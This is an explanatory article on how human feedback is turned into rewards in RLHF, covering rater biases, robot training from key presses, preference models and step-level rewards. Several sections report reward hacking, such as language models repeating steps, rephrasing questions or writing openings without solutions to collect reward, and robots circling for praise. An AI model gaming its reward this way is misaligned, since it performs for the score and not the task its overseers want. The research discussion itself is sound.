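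The length of an experience has little effect on how people rate it afterward. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students short and long versions of plotless film clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier. The long versions of the pleasant clips lasted three times as long, but their average enjoyment rating was 53 out of 100, compared with 50 for the short versions.

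The effect of a milder ending also appears outside the laboratory, though it is smaller. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a study of 682 patients. For a random half, doctors left the instrument still for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the end of the procedure less painful. These patients later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others.

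A rater who followed the peak-end rule would score conversation A at 3, because its last reply is also its best, and conversation B at 0.5. She would pick the better conversation but exaggerate the difference. If the replies scored +3 and −1 came in the opposite order, perhaps because the chatbot gave a good plan and then an unwelcome warning about its cost, her score for A would drop from 3 to 1. A model trained on such ratings could learn to save good news for last. She would also give ten mildly irritating replies the same score as two, so training on her ratings would do little to discourage long, irritating conversations.

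These experiments tested feelings about pain and films, and people may judge advice differently, for example because they can scroll back and reread a conversation before rating it. Ratings may also depend on whether the rater thinks the conversation is over. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe a study in which strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. Their feelings in the last session closely matched their view of the whole relationship, but only if they believed they would not meet again. A hired rater who will never see a conversation again may therefore give its ending more weight than someone who uses the same chatbot every day.

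Dividing an experience into parts can reduce how much the ending affects people's overall rating. In *On the Making of an Experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000), 54 students rated annoying sounds on a 100-point scale. They rated sounds that grew louder towards the end about 30 points more annoying than sounds that grew quieter. When the researchers divided the sounds with five-second silences, the difference fell to about 15 points. Rating a conversation in a few sections might have a similar effect, though raters could still give too much weight to a small setback within each section.

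Frequent ratings don't always remove the effect of the ending. The men in the cold-water experiment reported their discomfort continuously, and most still preferred the longer trial. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without those reports, 24 of 37 people preferred the longer trial, about the same proportion.

### Can training allow for short-sighted raters?

Developers could keep the same rating schedule and build raters' biases into the training instead. To do this, they need a description of how people value later rewards. Standard discounting shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. According to Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, much evidence suggests that people and animals instead use hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t days away by

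1 / (1 + kt)

A larger k means more impatience. With k at 0.2, $1.1 million tomorrow is worth about $917,000 today, so a person would take $1 million now instead. But the same person would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365, because those are worth about $14,800 and $13,500 today. With a standard discount factor, the choice would be the same in both cases. A rater with hyperbolic preferences might reward a reply that pleases her now over a more useful one, although she would choose the more useful one if both benefits were a year away.

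Such impatience may be justified. Fedus and colleagues explain that hyperbolic discounting can be sensible for someone who doesn't know how likely a later reward is to arrive. A user who dislikes a clarifying question may reasonably doubt that the chatbot will make good use of her answer.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured what happens when a learner misunderstands people's biases. They simulated people with hidden goals and had a program infer each goal from the person's behaviour. Some simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some discounted hyperbolically and some overweighted losses. When the program assumed that these people were rational apart from random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour.

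In one example, a person can walk to a small reward nearby or a large one further away. A short-sighted person heads for the small reward because the large one is too far off to notice. If a program assumes she considered both, it infers that she values them about equally. RLHF could make the same error if a rater prefers a quick guess only because they haven't thought about what a clarifying question would lead to.

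The program often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it assumed the wrong strength. Short-sightedness could even help when its extent was known. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly whatever their goal, so the program typically gave the true goal a probability of 25%, no better than chance. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and this difference in behaviour raised the figure to 50%. However, the people in these simulations demonstrated behaviour rather than rating it, and the gain depended on knowing how far ahead they looked, which developers would need to find out about their raters.

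Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a method that doesn't require a detailed model of each bias. In the Bradley-Terry formula, they multiply the difference between the two rewards by a number, β, which represents how reliably a rater chooses the better reply. With β at 1, the formula is unchanged. With β at 0.1, a rater picks a reply that is better by 1 point only 52% of the time, instead of 73%, so the choice reveals almost nothing. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have an AI judge estimate the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, then set β for that comparison:

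β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. A choice that looks biased gets a β close to 0 and has little influence on the reward model.

They tested the method on questions that each had a sound answer and an answer typical of a known bias. The simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with β fixed at 1 gave the sound answer only 1.8% of the time, because it learned to follow the majority. The untrained model gave it 42.4% of the time, and the model trained with the adjusted β gave it 67.6% of the time. For the sound answer to win, β for the biased choices must be less than a third of β for the sound ones. If β changed by the same amount for every comparison, the biased answer would still win three to one.

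The results depend heavily on how accurately the judge detects bias. The adjustment improved the model's score by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%. The method also needs some raters to choose well. If everyone prefers the quick guess, giving their choices less weight leaves no evidence in favour of the clarifying question.

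Horter and colleagues did not vary when or how often people gave ratings, and their questions, unlike the dinner example, had answers known to be sound. A user who prefers a quick guess may be short-sighted, or she may be in a hurry, and a judge that treated her choice as a bias would override what she wanted. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

### A training objective based on loss aversion

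Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method named after the psychologists who described loss aversion. It trains a model on single replies labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. For each reply, it calculates a score, r, for how much more likely the reply has become since training began, and compares this with a reference point, z, which is roughly the average change across the model's replies. The value of the reply is then

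good reply: w₁ / (1 + exp(−c(r − z)))

bad reply: w₂ / (1 + exp(−c(z − r)))

Training raises these values by making good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. The constant c sets how quickly further changes stop mattering. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much good and bad replies count, and a loss-averse version would make w₂ larger than w₁. Both are 1 by default, so KTO is not loss averse unless developers change them.

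Ethayarajh and colleagues tried several weights for good and bad replies. When bad replies counted twice as much as good ones, close to the human estimate of 2.25, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 30.5% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 53.5% to 47.0% on school mathematics. A programming score rose slightly. Making good replies count twice as much also lowered the reasoning and mathematics scores. With equal numbers of good and bad replies, they generally recommend giving the good ones between 1 and 1.5 times as much weight. They suggest that extra weight on bad replies may work better when avoiding harm matters most, such as when preventing toxic output.

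Good-or-bad labels can also reverse the result in the dinner example without any loss aversion. If the user labels each reply separately, conversation A gets one good label and one bad one, while B gets two good ones. The labels don't record that the plan in A was worth six times as much to her as either guess in B. When people give scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest converting them to labels and giving more weight to replies with extreme scores, which would preserve some of that difference.

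## What does a person mean by rewarding a single step?

The dinner example treated each rating as an amount of benefit, so a conversation was worth the sum of its ratings. But people who give feedback step by step often mean only that a step was the right move. A parent teaching a child to tie a shoelace says "good" after each correct loop, even though a half-tied lace is useless. A child who kept undoing and redoing the same loop to earn more praise would have misunderstood the parent, and a learning algorithm that adds up feedback can learn to repeat steps in the same way.

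Researchers encountered this problem when they let people train robots and game-playing programs by pressing one key to reward and another to punish. The experiments are small and mostly use simple games, but they show what goes wrong more clearly than chatbot data does.

### Learning from a key press

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe TAMER, a method they introduced in 2009. A person watches a program act and presses a key whenever they approve or disapprove. Because people take time to react, the program has to work out which action the person meant. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which a robot can take several actions.

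TAMER deals with the delay by dividing the reward from each key press among recent actions, according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. In one experiment, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds, with every value in that range equally likely. If a robot stops turning left and starts moving forward 0.25 seconds before the reward arrives, the turn takes up 0.15 seconds of that range and the forward movement takes up 0.1 seconds, so the turn gets 60% of the reward and the forward movement gets 40%.

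TAMER uses these shares to train a model that predicts how much reward the person would give for any action in any situation. The program then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, regardless of what might follow, which makes it a myopic learner.

Other systems match each key press to what the program was doing a fixed time earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues' method used a delay of 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that just over a second worked for its task and trainers. These delays only cover the time a person needs to react, so the feedback is still immediate.

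### Why praise can keep a robot from its goal

When programmers write a reward by hand, they rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone were the first to point out that systems learning from human reward nearly always discounted future reward more steeply. Some used 0.7 or 0.75, and TAMER used 0. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its value. Knox and Stone got some of these figures by emailing other researchers.

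Knox and Stone suspected that people's generosity was the cause. In an earlier experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when the program was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone found the same in 45 of 46 trainers from their earlier work. Eight of these trainers were teaching programs that could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris.

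Generosity causes trouble if the task ends when the program reaches a goal. Suppose a robot can walk in a circle and earn an average of +0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth

0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

Walking to a goal 19 steps away at the same rate is worth only

0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁹) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 8.7

Doubling the reward for every step towards the goal raises this to about 17.4, so the robot still does better by circling. For the direct path to match the circle, the trainer would have to give 50 for the final step, a hundred times the usual reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a final reward of 5 would be enough, and with 0.7, about 1.7. With a discount factor of 1, circling is worth an infinite amount, so no final reward can match it.

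Knox and Stone call a loop of behaviour that earns a net reward a positive circuit. A trainer can create one even while punishing every step away from the goal. If a step towards the goal earns +1 and a step away earns −0.5, a robot that keeps stepping forward and back gains 0.5 each round trip.

In their first test, Knox and Stone used reward models that 19 people had trained with TAMER for a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained new programs on those models with different discount factors. With a factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. These programs collected more predicted reward than those with a factor of 0, but did not reach the top.

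But the original trainers had been teaching a myopic program and might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead. For a fairer test, Knox and Stone recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest path took 19 steps, and each step lasted about 0.8 seconds. The robot learned by a new method, VI-TAMER, which uses the same kind of reward model but plans ahead. About 40 times per step, it recalculates how much future reward each square leads to, so the robot chooses almost the best possible actions for the rewards it has learned.

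Each person taught a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Performance fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Fewer robots reached the water all five times at 0.9 than at 0, and fewer still at 1. Both of these differences from 0 were statistically significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not.

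Of the 42 reward models that people created, 35 (83%) contained at least one positive circuit, although the article's overview gives 86.6%. All 35 would have kept a robot that planned with a discount factor of 1 from reaching the water.

Trainers tried to adapt. Most of those whose robots had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward, and one person teaching a robot with a factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Punishing every step would remove the circuits, because the robot could stop the punishment only by ending the task. But the robot would then head for any ending, even a bad one, so if the grid had a pit closer than the water, it would learn to jump into the pit.

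A chatbot trained on the sum of its ratings over a conversation could similarly learn to prolong conversations. If users rate most replies positively, a longer conversation has a higher total rating, whether or not it helps them. Standard RLHF avoids this by treating each reply as its own episode.

### Making the goal a new start

Knox and Stone's remedy was to stop treating the goal as the end of the task. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start, and the rewards it earned afterwards still counted towards the value of reaching the water. If every step earns +0.5, walking to the water and circling are now both worth 50, so even slightly higher rewards for walking to the water make it the better choice.

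Knox and Stone repeated the experiment in this form with 107 people. Performance was now about the same at every discount factor below 1, and the group with a factor of 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. They believe this was the first time a program had successfully learned from human reward while looking far ahead.

Robots that looked ahead were also better at finding a new route when the usual one was blocked. Knox and Stone placed an obstacle on the route for robots that had already learned it. With a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 still reached the water, compared with one of 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with a lower factor. When Knox and Stone started the robots from ten squares off the usual route, 18 of the 19 with a factor of 0.99 reached the water from all ten. A robot that looks ahead can learn where the trainer wants it to go as well as which steps the trainer likes.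 A myopic robot learns only the steps, so it needs more training when the route changes.

The remedy requires planning over every square, which is impossible in most real tasks. Knox and Stone tried a planner that mainly updated squares near the robot. Half the robots using it needed at least 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the full planner. Generous feedback probably caused this too. Visited squares had positive values while unvisited ones were still at zero, so the robot kept returning to familiar places.

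In a version with a pit, where reaching the pit or the water ended the task, the limited planner did better than the full one, probably because it was worse at finding the positive circuits. In any system that learns from badly interpreted feedback, improving the planner can make behaviour worse.

Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical applications at the time, but suggested that research work toward learners that look further ahead. Their evidence for myopia concerns how to interpret people's rewards, and it doesn't show that looking ahead is a bad idea when the reward measures what people want.

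### The same step can earn praise or blame

TAMER assumes that a person gives the same action the same reward whenever it occurs. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, people set a slider between −50 (harsh punishment) and 50 (generous reward). The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance, so it did not learn from this feedback.

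People judged a step partly by what the dog had done in earlier rounds. For two rounds, one group saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, a second saw it take a safe but slow route, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third round, all three groups saw it take the slow route. Its first step on that route got an average rating of +9.8 from those who had seen it walk through the green squares, −18.3 from those who had seen the slow route and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

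MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

advantage = value of taking this action − value of behaving as usual

An action's value is the total future reward that the learner can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as usual. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner usually takes the first, the second has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1 and deserves praise. Once the learner usually takes the third, the second action's advantage falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and it deserves criticism. When the learner always takes the best action, that action has an advantage of 0, so the trainer can stop giving feedback.

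This is a problem for a program that treats feedback as a fixed reward. If a trainer stops praising a robot because it has mastered a task, TAMER can count the silence as a lower rating and unlearn the task. MacGlashan and colleagues describe such a case with a real robot. Their method, COACH, uses feedback directly to make the latest action more or less likely, and makes no change when the trainer is silent.

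If feedback matches the learner's current advantage, there is also no point in adding up later feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows that later feedback averages zero, because the learner's actions are on average neither better nor worse than its usual behavior. But this holds only for fresh feedback. A reward model trained on old key presses may keep predicting praise for a step that the trainer praised only because it was better than what the learner usually did at the time.

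The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. People who had seen the slow dog twice saw no change in the third round, so the advantage was 0, yet they gave the lowest average rating of the three groups. Perhaps they were comparing the step with the best one available, as well as with the dog's past behaviour.

### What does a preference between two clips mean?

Comparing short clips of behaviour avoids the problem of generous raters, because a rater who likes both clips still has to pick one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised this approach, using clips one or two seconds long from video games and simulated robots. Clips are still common, although *SP3O* (2026) notes that nobody has justified using them instead of whole trajectories.

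To learn from these choices, a program needs an assumption about what people compare. The usual assumption is that they tend to choose the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second clip has the lower partial return because it includes the scrape, while the first ends before the crash, yet most people would say the second car did better.

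They propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best total from the start − (partial return + best total from the end)

The "best total" is the most reward anyone could still collect from that point. A clip has a regret of 0 if every action in it is the best available.

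The two models can differ, as in this simplified version of a delivery game from later work by some of the same researchers. A vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the game. It starts five moves from the goal, so the best total is 45. In one clip it moves two squares away from the goal and picks up a coin, and in the other it moves two squares closer.

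| | Towards the coin | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Moves left to the goal | 7 | 3 |
| Best total from there | 43 | 47 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1 + 43) = 3 | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 |

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will choose the coin 73% of the time if they compare partial returns, and the clip that heads for the goal 95% of the time if they compare regret. A program that assumes partial return when raters are using regret would learn from their choices to assign reward to the act of moving towards the goal.

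Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a similar game and found that regret predicted them better. Programs built on the regret model also learned to score higher on the game's real rewards. However, the model depends on raters being able to recognise the best action, which is easier in a simple game than in a field like medical advice.

In the dinner example, the user scored the clarifying question −1 and the first guess +0.5. If she compares how the two replies feel, she chooses the guess 82% of the time. Suppose she instead compares regret, and conversations A and B are the best that can follow each opening. Asking leads to a total of 2 and guessing to a total of 1, so the question has a regret of 0 and the guess a regret of 1, and she chooses the question 73% of the time. Training on her choices would produce different chatbots in the two cases, even though her feelings about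 the replies are the same.

### When a judgement is added up as a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if raters compare regret, a reward model trained on their choices learns the optimal advantage rather than rewards. The optimal advantage is the regret of a single action with the sign reversed, so the best action in any situation scores 0 and every worse action scores below 0.

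A perfectly learned advantage would be one of the step-by-step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. A program that used it as a reward could never total more than 0, and it could reach 0 only by choosing the best action every time, whatever its discount factor.

Real reward models contain errors, and comparing clips of equal length can't correct an error that adds the same number to every score. This doesn't change any prediction about those clips, but it can change the behavior of a program that adds up the scores.

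Suppose a robot loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot loses one point for the step and another for undoing it. If the reward model's scores are all 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal scores +1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. A robot that keeps stepping forward and back then gains 1 point each time, so without discounting it never finishes. If the scores are all 1.5 too low, every step loses points, so the robot heads for the nearest place where the task ends, even if that is a pit.

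TAMER chooses the action with the highest score. This avoids both problems, because adding 1.5 to every score doesn't change which action is best. The rule is myopic in that it ignores later scores, but each score already takes the future into account.

Knox and colleagues tested these ideas on small grid worlds, with simulated raters who compared regret. Over 1,080 runs, the best total a loop could earn was a good predictor of whether adding up the scores did better or worse than choosing the highest score. When a loop had a positive total, programs that added up the scores tended to avoid finishing.

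They also tried including some clips that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for every step after it. Comparing ordinary steps with these empty ones gives the model a zero point. These clips greatly improved the programs that added up scores, but did not remove the errors completely.

Christiano and colleagues had avoided some of this trouble by hiding the endings. In their video games, the program received no signal when it lost a life or a game ended, so it experienced one continuous game, much like Knox and Stone's robot. Their concern, however, was that endings would give the program hints about the task that did not come from human feedback. Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may have continued to make all episodes the same length partly because programs performed poorly otherwise.

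The same argument also makes it easier to defend how developers train chatbots. Ignoring everything after the current reply is hard to justify under the partial-return model, because a conversation has many turns, but it is correct under the regret model. A rater who prefers the reply that best serves the whole conversation has already considered the later turns, so the chatbot only has to choose the reply with the highest score. Whether single-reply training is short-sighted therefore depends largely on the raters and whether they can tell which reply will work out best.

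### Can developers change what raters mean?

Developers could try to make raters use whichever preference model their algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to do this with the delivery game. They taught all participants how the game awarded points, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths.

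The strongest method showed people the partial return or regret of each path as they compared it. Nobody told them to use the number, but their choices became more consistent with it. Developers can't do this in practice because they would already need to know the true rewards. The second method taught people how to calculate one of the two numbers before they started comparing paths. The third changed only the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

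In most of these experiments, every action had a predictable result. One follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a bad decision could turn out well by luck, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Some people saw the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make them consider both the points in the clip and where the vehicle ended up.

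| Method | Raters should compare | People (method / neutral) | Did choices move that way? | Did the program learn better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Teach the calculation | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
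| Teach it in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, possibly by chance | Yes |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Points and final position | 10 / 10 | Slightly, possibly by chance | Yes |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, possibly by chance | Mixed |

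Teaching people to calculate regret in one game did not make them use it more in another. They reported more trouble concentrating than people taught partial return, and the calculation may have tired them out. There was also less room for improvement, because regret already fitted the choices of untaught people better than partial return fitted the choices of people taught to use it. This supports the earlier finding that people naturally judge whether an action was right.

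Changing the question takes almost no effort, but it had small and sometimes unexpected effects. In the game with tunnels, the question about which path to start with unintentionally moved people significantly towards regret. The exact size of each effect is uncertain because the groups were small and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the learned rewards from graphs, without a statistical test. Still, developers have a reason to report the question they asked, since the same raters can give different answers when asked for the better immediate outcome than when asked for the better decision.

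### What raters expect the model to do next

Judging whether a step is right requires a guess about what will follow it. The regret model assumes that everything after the clip goes as well as possible, which may be too optimistic. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if raters prefer it and the trained car is clumsy, their feedback may lead the car to take that road and drive off the cliff.

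To test whether people consider this, the researchers showed them pairs of driving videos in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both legally. Before rating the pairs, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed clearly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so it may not reflect how they rate less obvious cases.

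A simulation showed how much a rater's wrong belief could lower a program's score. The program had to cross a grid with a goal and two cliff squares, and it sometimes moved at random. When it made no random moves, it averaged 7.92 with feedback from a simulated rater who knew this, but 3.47 if the rater thought that half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.36 with a rater who knew this and −8.45 with one who expected perfect play. When a tenth were random, however, it scored higher with a rater who expected none (3.11) than with one who knew the truth (1.47).

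Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a model's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour periodically during training. For chatbots, this could matter most for replies that help only if the next reply is good. A rater who has seen an early version ask about allergies and then suggest peanut noodles has good reason to mark down the question. If developers keep using that rating after the chatbot has learned to use the answers, they will train it not to ask.

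## Is finer feedback harmful, or only wrongly added up?

The robots circled instead of finding water because the program added up praise that people had meant as a judgement of each step. Giving feedback throughout the task did not cause the problem on its own. A developer could prevent this by asking for one rating at the end, but the learner would then have to work out which steps had earned that rating.

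### Why one score at the end slows learning

Suppose an AI model solves maths problems in 20 steps, and the quality of each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The model has two ways of doing the third step, and one is better by 1 point on average. If a rater scores the third step on its own, eight examples of each way bring the typical error in the estimated difference down to half a point:

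√(2 × 1 / 8) = 0.5

If the rater gives only a total for the whole solution, variation in the other 19 steps hides the difference. The total has a variance of 20, so the same precision takes 160 examples of each way:

√(2 × 20 / 160) = 0.5

With 100 steps, it takes 800.

This calculation treats the other steps as noise, which wastes information. A shopper can work out prices from receipts that show only totals. If tea and cake cost 5, tea and a sandwich 7, and cake and a sandwich 8, then tea costs 2, cake 3 and a sandwich 5. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analysed a method that does this with ratings, by looking for step scores that add up to the recorded totals. They proved that the disadvantage of learning from totals grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps, whereas earlier analyses had allowed for exponential growth.

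That can still take a lot of data. Under their guarantee, doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many examples for the same accuracy. The guarantee also assumes that the recorded data cover the situations a good policy would lead to. This assumption is much harder to satisfy for a language model, because each situation includes all the text so far and rarely recurs. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), labelling every step reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for a 20-step solution and 21.7 for a 100-step one.

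### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Researchers often give a learner extra rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example of the problem in which each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A lap of two moves towards the goal and two away earns 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 points, so enough laps earn more than reaching the goal.

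In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this. The developer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising it is. The bonus for moving from s to the next situation, s′, is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With a factor of 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. If a move towards the goal raises the potential by 3, a move away lowers it by 3, so the bonuses for a lap cancel and the cyclist loses 4 points.

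The same cancellation happens on every path. Let Φ₀ be the potential at the start, Φ₁ the potential after one step, and so on. After three steps, the discounted total of the bonuses is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The bonus for the first step adds γΦ₁, and the bonus for the second subtracts it again. Every other potential between the start and the end of the path cancels in the same way. If the task ends with a potential of 0, only −Φ₀ remains. Every policy starts in the same place and loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

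*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the potential must be 0 wherever the task can end. If a pit had a potential of 50 and the goal had 0, a robot could get more reward by jumping into the pit than by reaching the goal. Otherwise, the potential doesn't have to be accurate. A poor one may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. An ideal one equals the highest total reward still available from each situation. The bonus and the ordinary reward then add up to the optimal advantage, so even a learner that considers only the immediate reward chooses correctly.

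Other bonuses lack this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus for every step can favour longer trajectories, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which trajectory scores best.

The potential may change during training, for example if raters become stricter. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* reports that the guarantee still holds in this case, whereas *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly. The derivation suggests that both can be right, since the terms cancel as long as the number added on reaching a situation is the same one subtracted on leaving it.

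### The same ratings, used in two ways

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem when it starts, and a rater re-estimates that chance after each step. A developer could add up these estimates or add up the changes between them.

| Solution | Chance of success after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.6, 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Restates the problem twice | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
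| Stalls and gives up | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 2.4 | −0.2 |

Adding up the chances of success at each step gives a learner more reward for stalling and failing than for solving the problem directly. Adding up the changes in those chances removes the incentive to stall, because the changes always total the final result, 1 or 0, minus the starting chance of 0.2. This spreads the reward for the final result across the steps.

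In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) saw both effects in language models trained on maths. They estimated the chance of success at each step by having a second model, the prover, finish the solution many times. When they used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, the trained models only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased question, so each rephrasing got a high reward. When they instead rewarded the change in the chance of success, along with the final answer, the models needed five to six times fewer samples than with a reward for the final answer alone, and ended up over six percentage points more accurate.

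The choice of prover mattered because a single step hardly changes the chance of success for a very strong prover, which can recover from almost any step, or for a very weak one, which fails regardless. For models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the best prover in training was the 2-billion-parameter one. Human experts might have the same difficulty as strong provers. If they ask whether they could finish the solution themselves, they may see little difference between a good step and a useless one, so it would be better to ask whether the model could finish it.

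Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding changes in expected success is safe if the estimates are accurate, whichever policy is used to finish the task. They also proved that rewarding expected success itself can produce a much worse policy. In one task they constructed, the resulting policy scores at least a third of a point below the best policy on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What happens when developers reward each step

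In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared process supervision (feedback on each step) with outcome supervision (feedback only on the result) on maths word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) reported that a reward model trained with process supervision was clearly better at picking a correct solution from 500 attempts than one trained with outcome supervision. Outside mathematics, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate individual spans of text, and according to *SCAR* (2025), these ratings worked better than ratings of the whole text.

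Picking from finished attempts is an easier test than training, because the model writing the attempts can't adapt to the scores. During training, it may learn to earn high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), models repeated unnecessary steps to collect more reward. One proposed remedy rewards the difference between neighbouring step scores, which limits the total. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly describes models repeating early steps for partial credit, and subtracts 0.3 points from solutions that loop without reaching the answer.

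In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding up the scores was to blame. They trained a reward model on human labels of whether each step in a solution was correct, then used it to train other models. When they added up the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. Opening remarks about how to approach a problem scored higher than attempts to solve it, so the model learned to write the remarks and leave out the solution. By update 80, its average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

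They then valued each solution by its worst step instead. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.4. Another opening remark worth 0.9 raises the sum from 1.3 to 2.2 but leaves the minimum at −0.4. With this change, the model reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the updates needed with outcome rewards alone. The best versions from the two kinds of training had the same average over all five benchmarks, 48.3%. (The article lists 49.3% for step scores, but its five individual results average 48.3%.)

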